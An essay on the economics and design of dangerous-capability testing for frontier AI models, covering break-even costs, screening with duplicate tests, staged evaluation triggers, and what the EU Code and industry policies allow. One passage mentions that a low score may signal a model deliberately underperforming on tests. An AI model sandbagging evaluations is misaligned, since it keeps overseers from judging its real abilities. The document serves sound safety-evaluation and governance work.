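Suppose a test costs $200,000, about four times the estimated labour cost of Mythos 5.2's expert exercises. If it has an 80% chance of finding a hazard that is present in 2% of models, it will find the hazard in 1.6% of the models tested. The test breaks even if each finding averts a loss of $12.5 million.

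False alarms raise the break-even point to $18.6 million if the test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and each false alarm costs $2 million in unneeded safeguards and lost business. Delay can raise it far more. If waiting for the result costs the company $5 million in sales, the break-even point is $325 million, even without false alarms.

For a cheap question set, false alarms matter much more than the price. A set that costs $80 to run and finds the hazard as often as the expensive test would break even if a missed hazard cost $5,000, assuming no false alarms. With the same false alarm rate as the expensive test, it would break even at $6.1 million, or at about $620,000 if an alarm led only to a $200,000 follow-up test. Cheap tests are therefore better for deciding whether to test further than for deciding whether to restrict a model.

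The expected loss averted by finding a hazard is much smaller than the damage an attack could do. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and releasing a model with the hazard raises the chance of an attack by one percentage point. If the safeguards that follow a positive test prevent half of this added risk, finding the hazard averts $50 million of expected damage, or $40 million after subtracting $10 million for the safeguards. The test is then worth running despite the false alarms, but not if it causes the costly delay.

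A test prevents no harm if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having that ability, so testing a similar model for it would probably change nothing. Testing for the higher threshold, the ability to replace scarce weapons experts, might change what Anthropic does, because it plans to extend the protections to more uses once a model reaches that threshold. Even a result that changes nothing now can help the developer judge whether to skip the test on later models.

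The developer pays for the test and the safeguards, but most of the harm from a missed hazard would fall on other people. If the developer bore a tenth of the $50 million, finding the hazard would save it $5 million but cost it $10 million in safeguards, so on financial grounds alone it would be better off not knowing. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to have a say in which tests are mandatory.

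### Why the chance of a hazard is the hardest number to know

The 2% in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Chance that the hazard is present | Loss averted at which the test breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | $125 million |
| 2% | $12.5 million |
| 20% | $1.25 million |

If finding the hazard prevents $40 million in losses, the test is well worth its price in the second and third cases but a waste of money in the first.

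A developer who is unsure of the chance should average the plausible values rather than use the middle one, because the expected benefit is proportional to the chance. If the three values in the table are equally likely, their average is 7.4%, and the test breaks even at $3.4 million. Using the middle value of 2% would undervalue the test.

The chance that a model has the hazard is harder to estimate than the other quantities. The developer knows the price of the test and can estimate its sensitivity on small models trained to have the hazard. The size of the loss from a missed hazard may be just as uncertain as the chance, but one estimate of it can serve for many models. The chance differs for each model, and past models provide little evidence about it. If none of twelve past models had the hazard, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence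 that the rate is below 2% would take 149 models without the hazard.

Assumptions about unusual abilities matter even more. For a model predicted to be two standard deviations below a threshold, the chance that it was actually above the threshold was 0.004% with normally distributed gaps and 0.8% if one model in twenty had special training. The $200,000 test breaks even if a missed hazard would cost about $6 billion in the first case and $31 million in the second.

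Developers can start from their own forecasts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Suppose a developer expects a 50% chance of this within a year and plans six releases in that time. If each release is equally likely to exceed that tier, independently of the others, each has roughly an 11% chance of doing so.

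The developer then has to update this figure using the results of its cheap tests. If those tests would catch 80% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance from 11% to 2.4%, close to the figure in the example. If they would catch 98%, it falls to 0.2%, and if they would catch only 20%, it falls only to 9%. So the value of the expensive test depends on how well the cheap ones detect a hazard that few or no past models have had, and there is very little data on that.

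### What duplicate tests are good for

A coverage rule drops a test that closely matches another, but a duplicate can still lower the chance of missing a hazard. Suppose two tests of the same ability each catch 90% of dangerous models, and the developer acts if either is positive. If their misses are independent, both tests miss only 1% of dangerous models, so together they catch 99%. If the misses tend to coincide, the chance that both tests miss is

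$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is each test's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Dangerous models caught by at least one test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% |
| 1 | 90% |

The correlation between two tests' misses can be very different from the correlation between their scores. Two exploit tests may have a score correlation of 0.95 because both separate strong models from weak ones, yet miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons, such as a broken tool in one and an overly strict grader in the other. A biology test and a cyber test that share a scaffold or a token limit could both miss a dangerous model for the same reason. A good backup test therefore measures the same ability with different tasks, tools and graders, and preferably a different team runs it.

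A duplicate test adds less once the first has come back clean, so an expensive duplicate makes sense only for the most severe hazards. The earlier test catches 80% of dangerous models, so a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard from 2% to 0.4%. A second test with the same price and sensitivity would then break even only if a missed hazard cost about $61 million, almost five times as much as for the first test. That figure would be even higher if the two tests shared a flaw.

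Duplicate tests also expose faulty results. If two tests have a correlation of 0.95 and equally spread scores, the typical gap between a model's standardised scores is 0.32 standard deviations, and a gap of one standard deviation or more should occur only about 0.2% of the time. If the model does much better on a public test than on a private one, the public tasks may have leaked into its training data. If it does badly on only one of two agentic tests, elicitation may have failed on that test, for example because a tool didn't work, or the model may have an ability that only the other test measures.

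The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing results from different assessment methods on the same model. It also warns that very uneven performance on similar tasks may indicate a problem with the test. The pairs of tests with the most highly correlated scores are the best for spotting such problems, because their scores normally differ little. A coverage rule would also be most likely to drop a test from these pairs.

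### When a second test follows only a positive first one

In screening, the developer runs the second test only if the first is positive, and acts only if both are positive. If their errors are independent, two tests that each catch 90% of dangerous models catch 81% together. But the developer runs fewer expensive tests and gets fewer false alarms.

The table compares three approaches for 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and the two tests' errors are independent.

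| Approach | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Second tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 18 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Both tests, act if either is positive | 19.8 | 0.2 | 96 | 1,000 |
| Screening, act if both are positive | 16.2 | 3.8 | 2 | 67 |

If the second test costs $200,000, screening saves $187 million compared with running both tests on every model, but it misses 3.6 more dangerous models. Screening is the better choice only if each missed model costs less than about $52 million, or $104 million if a false alarm costs $2 million.

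A developer can make screening safer by lowering the threshold for a positive result on the first test. Suppose this raises the share of dangerous models that the first test catches to 99%, but also makes it flag 30% of safe ones. The two tests together then catch 89% of dangerous models, and the developer runs the second test 314 times instead of 67. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says in its guidance that developers may choose to test more models in depth than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test.

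### A staged design

These calculations suggest spending heavily on tests whose results could change a decision and lightly on others. The developer would name at least one test for each threat domain and run it on every new frontier model, however well other tests predict the result. The EU Code gives a minimum list of domains: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each required test should be hard enough that current models don't score near the maximum, and the developer should state in advance what result would change its decision.

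The developer can shorten the large question sets within each domain. The short versions should keep items from every topic, a few solvable items that no past model has answered correctly, and a small random sample. Agentic tests with only ten to fifty tasks have little to cut, so they would mostly stay whole.

The developer runs quick automated checks on intermediate versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls these leading indicators. They include general benchmarks, partial credit on difficult tasks, and how well the model predicts scientific text. Frequent checks produce many false alarms. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore lead to closer testing rather than an immediate halt.

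The developer runs the full suite when a stated trigger occurs, for example:

- The predicted range for a skipped test includes its danger threshold.
- The model's general scores rise by more than an amount set in advance.
- The developer has trained the model on tasks close to a hazard, or given it a new kind of tool or input.
- Two tests that normally agree give very different results, or a score is unexpectedly low.
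- Six months have passed since the last full run.

The Forum's guidance supports most of these triggers. It mentions deeper testing after preset performance increases or time limits, even when a model seems far from a threshold. It also treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible sign of a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance.

The evidence for the four parts of the design is uneven.

| Part | Evidence in favour | What is missing |
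|---|---|---|
| Required tests in each domain | GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber results were far better than its general score suggested | A comparable case in biology or autonomy |
| Shorter question sets | Experiments on general, knowledge and refusal benchmarks | Rates of missed hazards at real thresholds |
| Cheap checks during development | Some large developers already use them | Data on how often they give early warning |
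| Full testing at triggers | Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time for better tests | A comparison of different triggers on past models |

The Forum is cautious about early checks, saying that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark gain will translate into real-world ability. Some developers test an intermediate version of a model and use automated measures to check that later training has not changed it much, but the Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far.

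How long a developer can rely on light testing also depends on whether it can undo a release. Suppose a hazard persists from one release to the next, each release has a one-in-five chance of getting the right test, and the test finds the hazard 90% of the time. After five releases, there is still a 37% chance that the developer has not found it. That risk may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, where it can restrict access, but it is harder to justify for a model whose weights anyone can download. Even on the developer's servers, the Forum points out that restricting access later helps mainly with harms that grow gradually, not with a sudden catastrophe.

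### What the EU Code allows

The Code's safety chapter dates from July 2025, and the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

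Under the Code, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before it releases a model, and another if the reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. For its most capable models, it also updates its report to the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it can use "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. The developer chooses what triggers these evaluations, such as elapsed time, training compute or a stage of development, and has to justify the choice. A full assessment need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate for the model.

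Even a well-chosen, fixed list of tests would not be enough for a full assessment. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emerging abilities.

A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it has already assessed and found acceptable. Such a model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
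- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general and hazard-specific abilities.
- It has no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

The developer may disregard a small gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk. If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to commission outside evaluations or give independent researchers free access after release, but it must still run its own evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it left out.

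*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe, it can use that result for the smaller Sonnet, provided it applies similar safeguards.

The condition about scores is usefully strict because it applies to each benchmark separately, so a low mathematics score cannot offset a high cyber score. But it is hard to apply to short tests. If two equally capable models each pass about half of 41 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With ten such benchmarks, a model as capable as the reference would have only about a 0.1% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all ten. An 11-point margin on each benchmark would raise that chance to only about 18%, and it would let a model that was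 really 11 points better at building exploits pass the cyber comparison half the time.

The Code tells developers to account for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Presumably, a new model has to score further below the reference model when the test is noisier. A developer that shortens its hazard tests too much, making them noisier, may then be unable to show that a model qualifies.

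The exemption also assumes, as every small suite does, that cheap tests reveal hazards that only expensive tests measure directly. The condition about known differences partly protects against cases where they don't. A developer who had trained a model heavily on finding software flaws could hardly claim to know of no relevant difference, but an ability that emerged unintentionally could still be missed.

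GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that current requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so regulators struggle to compare results across companies. These differences also make it hard to check whether lighter testing has led to more missed hazards.

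### What industry guidance and company policies allow

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 guidance permits more shortcuts than the EU Code. A developer may start with a subset of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the results come close to a level of concern. Developers typically skip dangerous capability assessments for models that clearly fall below the frontier on broad measures, such as general reasoning. Some also exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless the models are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol was too close to the frontier for these exemptions, but a smaller model with intensive cyber training might qualify unless the developer recognised it as specialised.

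Anthropic has moved from a numerical trigger for comprehensive testing to a judgement. In October 2024, it set the interval at a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The same revision replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, partly because fixed tests may miss new risks.

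Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it first on 2 December. Under this version, Anthropic must report every three to six months on the risks of its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to do the same. Similar models can share an analysis.

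This trigger calls for a published analysis but doesn't specify which tests to run. The policy does not define "significantly", so outsiders cannot check whether a model should have triggered an analysis, as they could with a numerical rule. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyber abilities, so a model that improved only at building exploits might not trigger an analysis. Anthropic still tests cyber abilities and publishes the results in its system cards.

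OpenAI combines frequent automated evaluations with occasional expert-led "deep dives", which it continues to carry out. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it has built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep pace. This approach accompanied version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

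### How much time the rules provide

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators have recently worked faster. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio filed its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of its fifteenth business day.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Twenty business days would take up nearly all of that window. A screening procedure with two two-week stages would also just fit, but only if the second stage began as soon as the first ended. The Information reported in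 November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs in that time.
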